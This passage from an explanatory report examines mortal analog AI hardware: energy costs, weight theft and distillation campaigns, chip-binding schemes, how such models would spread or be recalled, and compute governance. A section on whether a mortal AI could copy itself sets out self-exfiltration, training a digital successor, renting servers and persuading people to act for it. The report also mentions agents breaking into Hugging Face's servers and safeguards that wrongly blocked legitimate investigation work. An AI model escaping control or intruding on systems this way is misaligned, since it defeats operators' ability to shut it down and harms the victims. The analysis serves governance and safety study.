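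The row for early failures assumes that devices break at random at a rate r of 0.2 a year, and that the owner retires any survivors after L = 5 years. The average service life is then

(1 − e^(−rL))/r ≈ 3.2 years.

Digital devices break too, but their owner can load the same weights into a replacement, while the owner of a mortal device has to spend energy teaching the new one. In this example, the larger device takes about five months to save as much energy as its teaching used, so any that fails sooner has used more energy than it saved.

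New versions of a model have a similar effect. If the owner of the larger device wanted a new version every year, five rounds of teaching would take 1,800 kilowatt-hours, still less than the device saves. Monthly versions would take 21,600, five times the savings. Later rounds might be shorter, since the device would already hold most of the new version's knowledge.

At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the larger device saves about $650 in electricity and the smaller one $6.50. If mortal hardware also cost $20 less to make, the budget for teaching the smaller device would rise to $26.50, most of it from savings on fabrication.

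These comparisons favor mortal devices because they set them against digital ones. An analog device with loaded weights might cut power use from 100 watts to 2. Making the device mortal would then save only one more watt, or about 44 kilowatt-hours over five years, and teaching it would use eight times that much energy.

### A shared base with a local part

Owners could avoid most of the teaching by making only a small part of the model specific to the device. The simplest way to do this is to train the model digitally, load its weights onto an analog chip and fine-tune them there.

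How much fine-tuning a chip needs depends partly on where it converts signals to digital form. According to Ulmann and colleagues, an ideal chip would stay analog until the final output to avoid the overhead of converters. But its signals would then have to stay accurate through many layers despite noise and device variation. The most efficient chips are therefore likely to be those where loaded weights perform worst and local training helps most.

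A good model of the hardware can reduce the training each chip needs. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes how increasingly refined digital models sped up training for BrainScaleS-2, the Heidelberg system that learned Pong. The models also helped reveal that the results of the system's weighted sums unexpectedly depend on how the terms are grouped. Training the shared base on such a model can adapt it to the peculiarities that all chips of a design share, so local training only has to handle the differences between individual chips.

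*Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a more radical division. A manufacturer would build a large general-purpose model permanently into analog hardware and might leave a small fraction of its weights adjustable. Fixed weights could be smaller and use less energy than programmable ones. As with other hard-wired chips, the factory's design would preserve the base model, while the adjustable weights could correct for manufacturing differences between chips or learn something new. However, users could not load a newer base model onto an existing chip.

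If 1 per cent of the weights are adjustable, perturbation needs about 1 per cent as many repetitions to estimate their slopes accurately. If the teaching energy, an invented figure of 360 kilowatt-hours, fell in proportion to 3.6 kilowatt-hours, even the smaller device would save about 40 kilowatt-hours overall.

The local part could also hold what Hinton calls fast weights, temporary changes to connection strengths that act as a short-term memory. He tells Sana that the brain uses them and today's networks don't. Digital processors are most efficient when they apply the same weights to many users' inputs at once, which is impossible if each user's input changes the weights. An analog device that serves one person would avoid this problem, and Hinton expects fast weights to work eventually, once people use conductances as weights. Losing the device's fast weights would matter little, because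 they would fade anyway, and the slow weights could come from a shared digital model.

### Data centres, robots and sensors

Data centres have the least to gain from mortal computation. They already spread the energy for fetching weights over many users' queries, and their operators replace models often. Being able to reload weights also helps when a learner fails during training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* points out that one such failure can slow or halt an entire run if the learners work in lock-step. Analog chips could still be useful there, but with weights loaded from a file.

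A robot runs on a battery and usually serves one owner, so it gains more from low power. If its motors draw 200 watts and its computer 100, cutting the computer to 1 watt makes the battery last about half as long again. But it also benefits from what other robots have learned. A shared base with a local part would suit it. The local part would adapt to the robot's own chip, and perhaps also to its worn joints and slightly misaligned camera. A data centre could use the fleet's recordings to train the next base digitally.

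Small sensors are the most plausible place for a fully mortal model. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* describes analog hardware as best suited to work that consists mostly of running a trained network and can tolerate errors, such as listening for a worn bearing in a pump. Longer battery life may justify building such a sensor, though saving $6.50 worth of electricity would not. A 10-watt-hour battery lasts 10 hours at 1 watt and about six weeks at 0.01 watts. The task is narrow and seldom changes, so a technician might be able to teach the sensor in an afternoon, next to the pump it will monitor, and would have to repeat that work if the sensor failed.

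## Model theft when weights work on one device

Weight theft is mainly a concern for valuable models, such as leading language models. Mortal computation largely protects against copying, because the learned values work on only one device and a copied file is useless elsewhere. A thief could still take the device, measure it, or ask the model questions. Asking questions works almost as well on a mortal device as on a digital one.

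### Why weight files are a target

The research organisation RAND calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work. Producing them takes large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and a thief can use them without making those investments. The developer can't monitor a stolen model or cut off access to it. Even a trillion 16-bit weights take up only two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive and can be transferred over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour.

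RAND's report describes 38 ways of attacking weights and five levels of security against them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company that co-wrote the report. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and level 5 is meant to stop a state that has made the developer a priority target. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, estimates that most leading laboratories are between levels 2 and 3, but this is one person's guess because the laboratories don't publish this information.

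### Copying the stored values

On the small chips that Afroz and colleagues tested, a thief with only a copy of the weights would have failed. Weights trained to tolerate variation, like those of Xu and colleagues, are less well protected because they are more likely to work on a thief's chip. An owner may still want them so that the model keeps working on a warm day.

A file stolen from a chip could be even more useful to a thief if its weights were first trained in software. When Schmitt and colleagues fine-tuned such weights on the original BrainScaleS system, the weights changed only slightly. A thief might therefore be able to run the stolen values on an ordinary computer. If the chip's components deviate only a little from their nominal values, the stolen model would probably work nearly as well as the owner's original software-trained model.

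### Taking the device

Someone who takes the device has both the weights and the only hardware they work on, so binding the weights to the device doesn't protect against this kind of theft. If the device is a consumer product, like Hinton's talking toaster, a would-be thief can buy one instead of stealing it.

Mortality does limit what a thief can do with a stolen model, because the model runs only on the stolen device. A stolen digital model runs on as many processors as the thief can afford, and the owner may never notice the theft because the original is still there. The owner of a mortal device would know it was gone.

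The owner could protect the device with a password, or with a circuit that erases the weights if anyone opens the case. Erasure is a reasonable precaution for a digital model because the owner can reload the weights after a false alarm, but on a mortal device a false alarm could destroy the only working copy.

### Measuring it closely

A thief with the device and a good laboratory can try to measure its components or build a digital twin of it, as an owner would to move the model to new hardware. The thief has only half the owner's work to do, because the twin runs on any computer.

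Some features of analog chips make their weights easier to steal. A memristor chip keeps its weights when it is switched off. The currents in its crossbars depend directly on those weights, so the chip's power use can reveal information about them, just as a digital chip's power use can reveal a secret key. Noise and the summing of many currents hide the individual weights only partly.

Anything that makes a chip easier to calibrate also makes its model easier to steal. If an owner adds connections for reading internal signals so that a replacement chip can learn faster, anyone who gets hold of the original can use them too. The irregular hardware Hinton imagined would be harder for both the owner and a thief to measure.

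### Asking it questions

Chip A from the copying example has gains of 1.25 and 0.80. A thief who copies its settings gets 0.80 and −1.25. On an ordinary computer, which lacks these gains, the settings turn the inputs 1 and 0.8 into 0.80 − 1.00 = −0.20, when the correct answer is +0.20. Another thief tries two inputs on the chip without seeing its settings. The chip outputs 1 for (1, 0) and −1 for (0, 1). These outputs are the effective weights, which include the chip's deviations and therefore work on any computer.

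In this case, the thief gets a better copy by asking the model two questions than by stealing the file. The weights of a network with many layers are harder to recover, but the thief can train a student model on its answers. Model extraction is strictly a broader term than distillation attack because it also covers recovering the weights themselves, as in the two-input example, though Lawfare treats the two as the same thing.

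Hardware security has a close parallel in the physical unclonable function, or PUF. This is a circuit whose response to an input depends on accidental manufacturing differences, so that no two chips respond alike. In one type, the arbiter PUF, two signals race through a series of stages, and the input determines at each stage whether their paths cross. The output is 0 or 1, depending on which signal arrives first. It can be written as

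r = sign(w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ),

where the w's come from tiny differences in delay and the φ's are +1 or −1, depending on the input. This is a single unit of a neural network whose weights are manufacturing accidents.

The chip is called "unclonable" because no factory can make a second one with the same delays, but its behaviour may still be easy to copy. Anyone who has seen enough of its responses can train a model to predict the others. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2026) cites several studies that use deep neural networks to imitate more elaborate designs.

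A mortal language model would be harder to protect from copying than a PUF. A PUF's designer can combine circuits until the responses look random, because nobody needs them to make sense. A language model's answers have to be useful to customers, which also makes them good data for training a copy.

### Distillation without permission

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic said that others were distilling their models without permission. Google mentioned one attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. In a 12 February letter to a US House committee, OpenAI wrote that Chinese companies were using "third-party routers" to get around its access restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The article adds that many people accuse the US developers themselves of training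 on others' data without permission.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which describes over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese AI companies.

By September the numbers were much larger. The table shows the counts in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and their daily averages, since the counts cover periods of different lengths.

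| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic had earlier told US lawmakers that Alibaba was responsible for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare. The two counts are consistent if the campaign accelerated after 5 June. The remaining eight weeks would then account for at least 122 million exchanges, or about 2.2 million a day, and Anthropic reports a daily peak of nearly 3 million.

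Anthropic made these attributions itself, using network addresses, request metadata and, in some of the February cases, information from other companies. Nobody outside the company appears to have published a check of the counts. Anthropic also has an interest in the claims because it competes with the accused companies and cites their campaigns to support US export controls on chips.

Others have backed the general accusation. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Senate in April that there was "strong evidence" of distillation by Chinese companies. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Five of the six are among the seven that Anthropic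 named. This overlap adds some support, but the agencies' findings may not be fully independent, because Anthropic shares its own with the authorities. China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the student models learned. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That is plausible, because the companies were training models that were already capable.

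A developer can limit how much useful training data a copier gets by querying a model. The most valuable data are reasoning traces, the steps a model works through before it answers, and Claude now shows users only a summary of them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that new measures have reduced harvested data by 90 to 99 per cent. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, this figure covers reasoning data and comes from internal evaluations, and Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

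Final answers can't be hidden in the same way, because customers pay for them. A thief's questions are also hard to tell from a customer's. Anthropic says that within ten days Moonshot forwarded to Claude almost 300,000 requests from its own customers, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of the answers for training.

Mortal hardware would hinder such campaigns mainly by being slow. If an answer has 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to 151 billion tokens, which would take a single device nearly 480 years at ten tokens per second. But a company with millions of customers would need many devices, and about 3,500 running around the clock could supply 3 million such answers a day. The devices' answers would differ slightly, but that needn't matter for a student model trained on all of them.

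### Tying a digital model to one chip

Developers can make a weight file usable on only one chip without using analog hardware. The simplest method is to encrypt the weights and keep the key in a protected part of the processor called a trusted execution environment, which decrypts the weights only after checking that approved software is running. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), RAND's 167 recommended security measures include this one, and Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics processor to support it.

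Decryption restores every bit, so a model decrypted with the right key loses no accuracy. Without the key, the file looks like random numbers, and a network loaded with them would do no better than chance. The encrypted file is also useless as a starting point for training, whereas weights copied from an analog chip can speed up another chip's training. So encryption is the better defence against a thief who only copies the file.

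The weak point of encrypting the weights is the chip, which has to decrypt them to use them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that trusted execution environments were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside, with a minimal interface for requests and answers. Such a module would confine a model to hardware much as mortal computation does, but its owner could load the same weights into a replacement module.

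A physically unclonable function (PUF) removes the need to store a key. When an SRAM memory cell powers up, it settles at 0 or 1 before any data is written to it, and in most cells small differences between transistors make it settle the same way every time. A chip can read a few thousand cells at start-up and derive the same key each time. The transistor mismatch that would tie an analog chip's weights to one device thus provides the key, while the network itself stays digital and exact.

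Some cells settle differently from one start to the next. If each of a key's 256 bits had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the key would be right only about twice in a million attempts. One wrong bit makes the decrypted weights useless, so the chip needs extra cells and an error-correcting code. Heat makes the key harder to recover, and Lyu cites a study of how temperature changes affect PUFs of this kind.

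*Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (2022) locks a model to one chip by encrypting it with a key from the chip's PUF. According to the paper, an earlier scheme for image-recognition networks sometimes had to adjust the weights to get stable PUF responses, which affected accuracy. *RBNN* (2021) combines a PUF key with a user's key, so that a network works only for one user on one device. It is meant for cheap devices with no secure place to store a key.

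A PUF used only to make one key doesn't show outsiders the many responses they would need to imitate the PUF. But the key is still present inside the chip while in use, and a thief with good enough instruments may be able to extract it. *Modular Federated Learning* (Vicente et al., 2025) therefore overstates the protection when it says that a PUF key excludes any possibility of cloning, reverse engineering or extraction.

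A network can also be trained to need a hardware key. *RBNN* describes a method by Chakraborty and colleagues in which an internal unit's output depends on the key as well as on its input. Suppose the chip multiplies a unit's total by +1 or −1, depending on one bit of the key, and then turns negative totals into zero. If that bit stands for −1 during training, the network learns weights that give a total of −3 where the unit should output 3. The right chip turns −3 into 3. On any other computer, the total stays at −3 and the unit outputs zero. With a random key, about half the units' totals would have the wrong sign.

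Such a network needs no decryption, so the chip never holds a portable version of its weights. In this respect it is the digital method most like mortal computation. It also has a similar weakness, because the stolen weights still contain much of what the network learned, and a thief with suitable data could try to retrain them to work without the key. Mortal weights have one advantage, because a thief who learns a few hundred key bits can unlock the whole digital network, while an analog chip has a separate deviation for every component.

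*MimosaNet* (Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth, 2019) makes a digital network fragile to stop thieves from altering a stolen network slightly and claiming it as their own. The method converts a trained network into one that gives the same responses but is extremely sensitive to changes in its weights. For example, a weight of 1 can be written as 1,001 − 1,000. Increasing the first number by 1 per cent then raises the result from 1 to about 11. An exact copy would still work on any digital computer, so the fragility prevents modification but not copying. It would also make the network very poorly suited to an analog chip.

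The most permanent kind of binding builds the weights into the chip's transistors. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* reports that the company Taalas makes such chips, each for one model, and that they produce about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, roughly ten times as many as a graphics processor. The device has no weight file to copy, though the factory does. But the chip's speed would help someone steal the model by querying it and collecting the answers. A single chip could produce 151 billion tokens in a little over 100 days, and if customers run the chips themselves, the developer can't stop the theft by banning an account.

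### What the owner gives up

If a company stores copies of a digital model in several cities and loses one data centre to fire, it can have the model running elsewhere the same day. The owner of a mortal device can save its settings and use them to undo tampering or a training mistake, provided the device still works and hasn't drifted too far. If the device is destroyed, the saved settings are of little use to the owner, just as they would be to a thief who didn't have the device.

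As a precaution, the owner can teach a second device in advance. If each device has a 5 per cent chance of failing in any year and a replacement takes a month to teach, the surviving device has about a 0.4 per cent chance of failing during that month. Keeping the devices in different buildings reduces the risk that one fire destroys both, but the owner then has to guard two places as well as pay for teaching twice.

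A recording of the device's answers can be used to train a student model on any hardware, so it would be worth more to a thief than the device's own weights. The same is true of a digital twin. Any backup that lets the owner move the model to other hardware would let a thief do so too, unless the owner encrypts it. Encryption good enough to protect the backup could also have protected an ordinary weight file.

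Most owners would probably still have a weight file that could be stolen. If engineers train a large model in software and fine-tune it on each chip, the software version is the most valuable thing to steal, and the chips' weights are only variations on it. A mortal device that learns by distillation may also have a digital teacher, whose weight file could be stolen too.

The owner would still gain some security, because the file could be kept in fewer places. A company that serves a digital model has to keep the weights on every server that answers queries. A company with an analog model needs the software version only when it makes or retrains devices, so it could otherwise keep the file on an encrypted drive with no network connection.

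## How models would spread if they could not be copied

A model can leave its developer's control through theft or publication, and many developers choose to publish. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on such models, points out that nobody can recall one after its release. Spreading a mortal model would instead require manufacturing and teaching a device for each new instance.

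### Published weights today

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Cumulative downloads rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026. These figures don't show how many copies are running, because any request for a model file counts as a download. An automated test that fetches the same model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it on a thousand machines adds one.

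Users also publish altered versions of models. Alibaba's Qwen models had 151,448 of these on Hugging Face by summer 2026, and 180 to 210 more appeared every day, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research.

About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted were of small models, with fewer than 10 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, such a model takes up less than 20 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. The largest open-weight models need far more computing power but are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

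Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can publish closed weights at any time but can't take them back afterwards. The provider of a closed model can monitor how people use it, suspend accounts and give every user a repaired version at once. After an open release, a repair reaches only the people who choose to install it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that users can also remove a model's safeguards by retraining it on harmful examples. Only one skilled team needs to do this, because it can publish the result for everyone else.

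Governments could still make a published model harder to get. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that most users depend on sites like Hugging Face or on cloud companies, and that a US ban could apply to both. That seems right for ordinary users and businesses, but a ban wouldn't delete copies on private drives or apply to platforms abroad. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads over a recent year, according to Hugging Face (2026), so one country's rules would cover only part of the supply.

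Developers can control a model much more easily before they publish its weights. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Free copying also has benefits. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), credits open-weight models with making AI more transparent and the market less concentrated. Hugging Face benefited from open-weight models after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026. The safeguards of leading closed models misclassified its investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and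 can lack oversight*.

### Twelve doublings

How much mortality would slow a model's spread depends on how the devices learn.

Suppose a company has one trained mortal device and a warehouse full of blank ones. A trained device can teach one blank device in a month, after which both can teach. The number of trained devices doubles every month and reaches 2¹² = 4,096 after a year. (The teaching time is invented.)

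Sending a digital model with a trillion weights over a fast connection takes under half an hour. If every machine that has the file sends it to one other machine in each round, 4,096 machines will have it after twelve rounds, which take less than six hours. Each copy needs an expensive machine to run on, but many suitable machines already exist, and they can switch from one model to another in minutes. A mortal device that already holds one model would need another month of teaching to hold a different one.

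If each device teaches k students at a time and a round of teaching takes m months, the number of trained devices after a year is

N = (1 + k)^(12/m).

The table shows how the result changes when one assumption in the example changes.

| Assumption | Trained devices after a year |
|---|---|
| Each device teaches one other per month | 4,096 |
| Each device teaches two at a time | 531,441 |
| Teaching takes two months | 64 |
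| Only the original device teaches | 13 |
| 5 per cent of devices fail every month | about 2,200 |
| The factory makes 100 blank devices a month | at most 1,201 |

The assumption of one student per teacher is the least realistic. If the owner records a teacher's answers and gives the file to every blank device, they all learn at the same time, and 4,096 of them are ready a month after the recording is finished. A million would take no longer if the owner had enough blank devices and the equipment to train them.

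Recording also keeps every student only one round of teaching away from the original device. With doubling, the average device after a year is six rounds away, and one device is twelve rounds away. If each round lost 1 per cent of the teacher's skill, the average device would keep about 94 per cent of the original's skill.

But a recording is an ordinary file. If the owner publishes it, anyone with blank devices can train them on it, and the owner cannot recall it, just as a developer cannot recall published weights. The same is true of weights that engineers train in software and then fine-tune on each chip. The slow doubling in the example therefore applies only if everything the model has learned is stored solely in the devices.

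### Could a mortal AI copy itself?

A digital AI system could copy itself by getting hold of its own weight file, moving it to another computer and starting it there. The UK AI Security Institute has found that AI models are getting better at simplified versions of the steps this would take. The worry is that shutting down the original would leave the copies running.

Mortality would make it harder, but not impossible, for an AI system to spread. If a mortal system sent its weights to another machine, they wouldn't work there. To make a second instance of itself, it would need a blank device of the right design, someone to connect it, and perhaps weeks of teaching, all of which are easier to notice than a file transfer. As long as there was only one instance, switching off its device would stop it.

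However, the system could train a digital student, starting from a capable open-weight model that is free to download. At ten tokens per second, the system could generate about 26 million tokens in a month, or 26,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. That is far too little to train a language model from scratch, but enough to fine-tune an existing one. In the experiments on subliminal learning, about 10,000 answers could pass on a preference, although those students started as the same model as their teacher.

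The student wouldn't be a faithful copy, but if the mortal system is dangerous because of one goal or skill, a student with that goal or skill could be dangerous too, and it could then spread as a file. The system's operators could make this much harder by denying the system access to other models and to the computing power for training them. They would have to take the same precautions with a digital system.

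A mortal system could also do harm without a successor. If it had an internet connection, it could rent a digital model, run programs on distant servers or persuade people to act for it. In remarks about AI in general, reported by MIT Sloan, Hinton warns that systems unable to pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers". A program that the mortal system left on a rented server would keep running after someone switched off the system's own hardware.

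These limits are inferences from what digital systems can do, since no large model runs on mortal hardware. They suggest that mortality would make an AI system easier to switch off, but that its operators would still have to restrict what it could access.

### Cheap devices could spread widely

Models bound to their hardware could become common even if they are hard to copy, as cars have. If Hinton's one-dollar language model for toasters became possible, factories could sell millions of them, including to people who can't afford the chips that today's largest open-weight models need. Mortal hardware could then put more models into private hands than weight files do now, though both the price and this effect on access are speculative.

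The developer would know no more about how buyers used these devices than it does with open-weight models, which also run on the user's own hardware. If a device could keep learning after it was sold, its owner could train away the safeguards. The altered weights wouldn't work on other people's devices, so one skilled team could no longer remove the safeguards for everyone by publishing its weights. It could publish the training examples instead, but every owner would have to run the training, which would probably deter casual users more than determined ones.

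### Testing one device says little about the next

Every copy of a digital model has practically the same weights, so a safety test of one copy covers the rest if they run with the same settings and surrounding software. Mortal devices would each have their own weights, so one device might refuse a dangerous request in testing while another from the same factory complies. Nobody knows how often this would happen, because there is no large set of such devices to compare.

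A manufacturer could test a random sample, as makers of other products do. Suppose it makes a million devices, tests 100 of them and finds no fault. If a share p of all the devices had the fault, the chance of missing it would be

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰,

which is about 5 per cent when p is 3 per cent. So the manufacturer can be fairly confident that no more than 3 per cent of the devices are faulty, but that still allows for 30,000 of them. Bringing the limit down to 1,000 faulty devices would take a clean test of about 3,000. For a mild fault that might be good enough. If a single faulty device could help someone make a biological weapon, the manufacturer would have to test every one.

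Test results would also go out of date, because the components drift and some devices would keep learning. Tse and colleagues advise developers to retest a model whenever its training data, training methods or architecture change materially. If continued learning counts as such a change, a device that learns every day would need testing for as long as it was in use.

Developers of open-weight models already face a version of this problem, because other people can alter a published model. Tse and colleagues recommend testing the range of variants it could become, including ones that testers deliberately retrain to be as harmful as possible. A maker of mortal devices could do the same to find out how harmful a device might become, which testing a random sample of normal devices wouldn't show.

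Tse and colleagues warn that when many products rely on the same few digital models, a single flaw can cause failures in all of them at once. Mortal devices would differ from one another, so a trick that makes one misbehave might fail on others. But devices that learned from the same teacher would probably share its biases and mistakes, so the protection could be slight.

### Corrections as lessons

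A developer who finds a fault in a digital model can change the weights and send out a new file. To make the same correction on mortal devices, the developer must change each device's settings differently, as with the two chips in the copying example.

The developer could send out lessons instead. Suppose a household assistant gives dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products. The developer distributes a file of questions with correct answers, and every device trains on it overnight. A million devices can train at the same time, so the update need not take long.

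Checking the result would be harder, because some devices would learn the correction less well than others and the training could damage something that had worked. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning digital models on harmless, commonly used data can accidentally weaken their safeguards. If mortal devices behaved similarly, each would need a test after every correction. The developer would also depend on owners to connect their devices and accept the correction, just as it depends on users today to install a repaired open-weight model.

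An ordinary digital filter between the device and the user could handle some faults without retraining by blocking dangerous questions or answers. The filter would be the same on every device, so the developer could update every copy with a single file. An owner who could open the case might bypass it.

### Recall by seizing devices

If a mortal model turned out to be dangerous, collecting or destroying the devices it runs on would remove it from use. Seizing computers doesn't work for a published digital model as long as one copy of the file survives.

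A recall would have to be thorough. Suppose the authorities seize 99 per cent of the 4,096 devices in the growth example. The remaining 41 could teach new ones, and with monthly doubling there would be more than 4,096 again within seven months, whereas a digital model could recover from a single file in hours. Seizing the blank devices too would prevent this regrowth. The recall would also fail if someone had kept a recording of the devices' answers or trained a digital student on them.

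Recalling a model would depend as much on knowing where its devices are as on having the power to seize them. A few thousand large machines in data centres would be easy to find, but millions of one-dollar chips in toasters would not. Cheap devices would therefore make a model more widely available and harder to recall, as open weights do, even though nobody could copy it.

A government could also abuse the power of recall by taking a useful model away from people it wanted to silence, which is much harder when the model is a file that anyone can hide. If officials destroyed every device and later learned that the danger was a false alarm, everything the devices had learned would be lost unless someone had recorded it. They could avoid that loss by locking the devices away until they were sure the danger was real.

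## Compute governance for analog and device-bound AI

Compute governance means monitoring or restricting AI through the hardware it runs on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that hardware is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models, which are easy to copy. A chip is a physical object with limited capacity, and its owner can keep others from using it. A mortal model would also be tied to a physical object, which might make it easier to control than a digital one. But the cheap, low-power hardware Hinton imagined would lack much of what makes today's AI chips easy to control.

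### Four properties of AI chips

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is a good point of control because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a few companies dominate its supply chain. They are referring to the expensive digital chips in data centres.

Such data centres are detectable because they are large and use a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 processors draws more than 25 megawatts. If an analog cluster did the same work on a hundredth of the power, it would draw 250 kilowatts, roughly as much as 200 US households use. It might still need a lot of space, since GPT-3 alone would fill about 19,000 chips at the density of IBM's analog chip. An inspector might therefore notice the cluster by its size before its power use. A finished household device that runs one model on a few watts would give no outward sign that it was running one.

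Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Most users of AI chips rent them from cloud companies, so a government can restrict many users' access through a few firms. Someone who owns a toaster with a built-in AI model rents nothing, so the government would have to block the sale or confiscate the toaster. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so rules for them affect almost no one else. Rules for chips in household appliances would affect far more people.

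The supply chain is concentrated because the most advanced chips are hard to make. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Hinton's circuits would need less precision, so older factories might be able to make them. In 2020, TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and finer, while TSMC and Samsung together had about 74 per cent of the market across all generations. Production of older chips is therefore less concentrated, though still far from evenly spread. This point of control would not apply to hardware grown without such factories.

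Sastry and colleagues doubt that alternative hardware will matter soon. They expect neuromorphic chips, whose design imitates the brain, to be useful mainly for running trained models and to depend on the silicon supply chain in the short term. They consider optical computing mostly speculative. Analog experiments since then give little reason to disagree, and even Extropic's unusual chip relies on existing factories.

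The remaining issue is quantifiability. A regulator can count digital chips and read their speed from a data sheet, but it is often unclear what to count for analog hardware.

### How the rules measure computation

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so classify it as having systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (European Commission, *Article 51*, version of 27 July 2026). A lower threshold of 10²³ helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, but a model above it can fall outside the category and one below it can fall inside, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Training by backpropagation takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with a trillion weights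 crosses the higher threshold after about 1.7 trillion tokens.

The US export rules instead measure the speed of a chip. The relevant entry on the control list is 3A090, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) prints in full. It defines a chip's total processing performance as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

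added up over all processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations (a multiplication and the addition that follows), in trillions per second. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. A chip that performs 300 trillion of these per second on 8-bit numbers scores 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800. At that level, exporting it to any country requires a licence, with some exceptions. Lower scores can also trigger the rule if the chip packs its performance into a small area, but chips below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. A copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, last checked in August 2026, still tells applicants for a licence to state the TPP.

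The entry partly covers analog chips. It names neural processors and in-memory processors, but it applies only to circuits with at least one "digital processing unit". A crossbar chip with a digital controller might qualify, but an exporter could argue that the crossbar's multiplications don't count because they happen outside the controller. A purely analog chip seems to fall outside the entry, however fast it is.

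### Trying the formula on a crossbar

Suppose regulators do count the crossbar's multiplications. A hypothetical crossbar with 256 × 256 weights that completes a pass in 100 nanoseconds performs 65,536 multiply-accumulates per pass, or 0.66 trillion per second. With 8-bit inputs, its TPP is 2 × 0.66 × 8, or about 10.5. The table shows how TPP depends on the design, and how many weights a chip made of such crossbars could hold before it reached a TPP of 4,800.

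| Invented design | TPP of one crossbar | Weights on a chip that scores 4,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 nanoseconds per pass, 8-bit inputs | 10.5 | 30 million |
| The same with 4-bit inputs | 5.2 | 60 million |
| 8-bit inputs, but every eight columns share a converter | 1.3 | 240 million |
| 1 millisecond per pass, 8-bit inputs | 0.001 | 300 billion |

At a millisecond per pass, a signal that goes through 100 layers in turn produces a token in a tenth of a second, which is fast enough for conversation. One slow chip could therefore hold more weights than GPT-3 and run a conversation without reaching the limit. Nobody can build such a chip today, but if the model were spread over thousands of chips, each would be even further below the limit, because the entry scores chips separately. The formula suits its original purpose of identifying chips that can train large models or serve many users at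 once, but it is a poor measure of how much a single-user device has learned.

Bit length is harder to assign. If a converter feeds the crossbar, the maker can state how many bits the converter accepts. A chip that receives analog signals straight from a sensor has no converter, so its input has no set bit length. An engineer could estimate one by counting the signal levels that can be distinguished from the noise. If a current can reach 100 microamperes and the noise is 1 microampere, there are about 100 distinguishable levels, or log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits.

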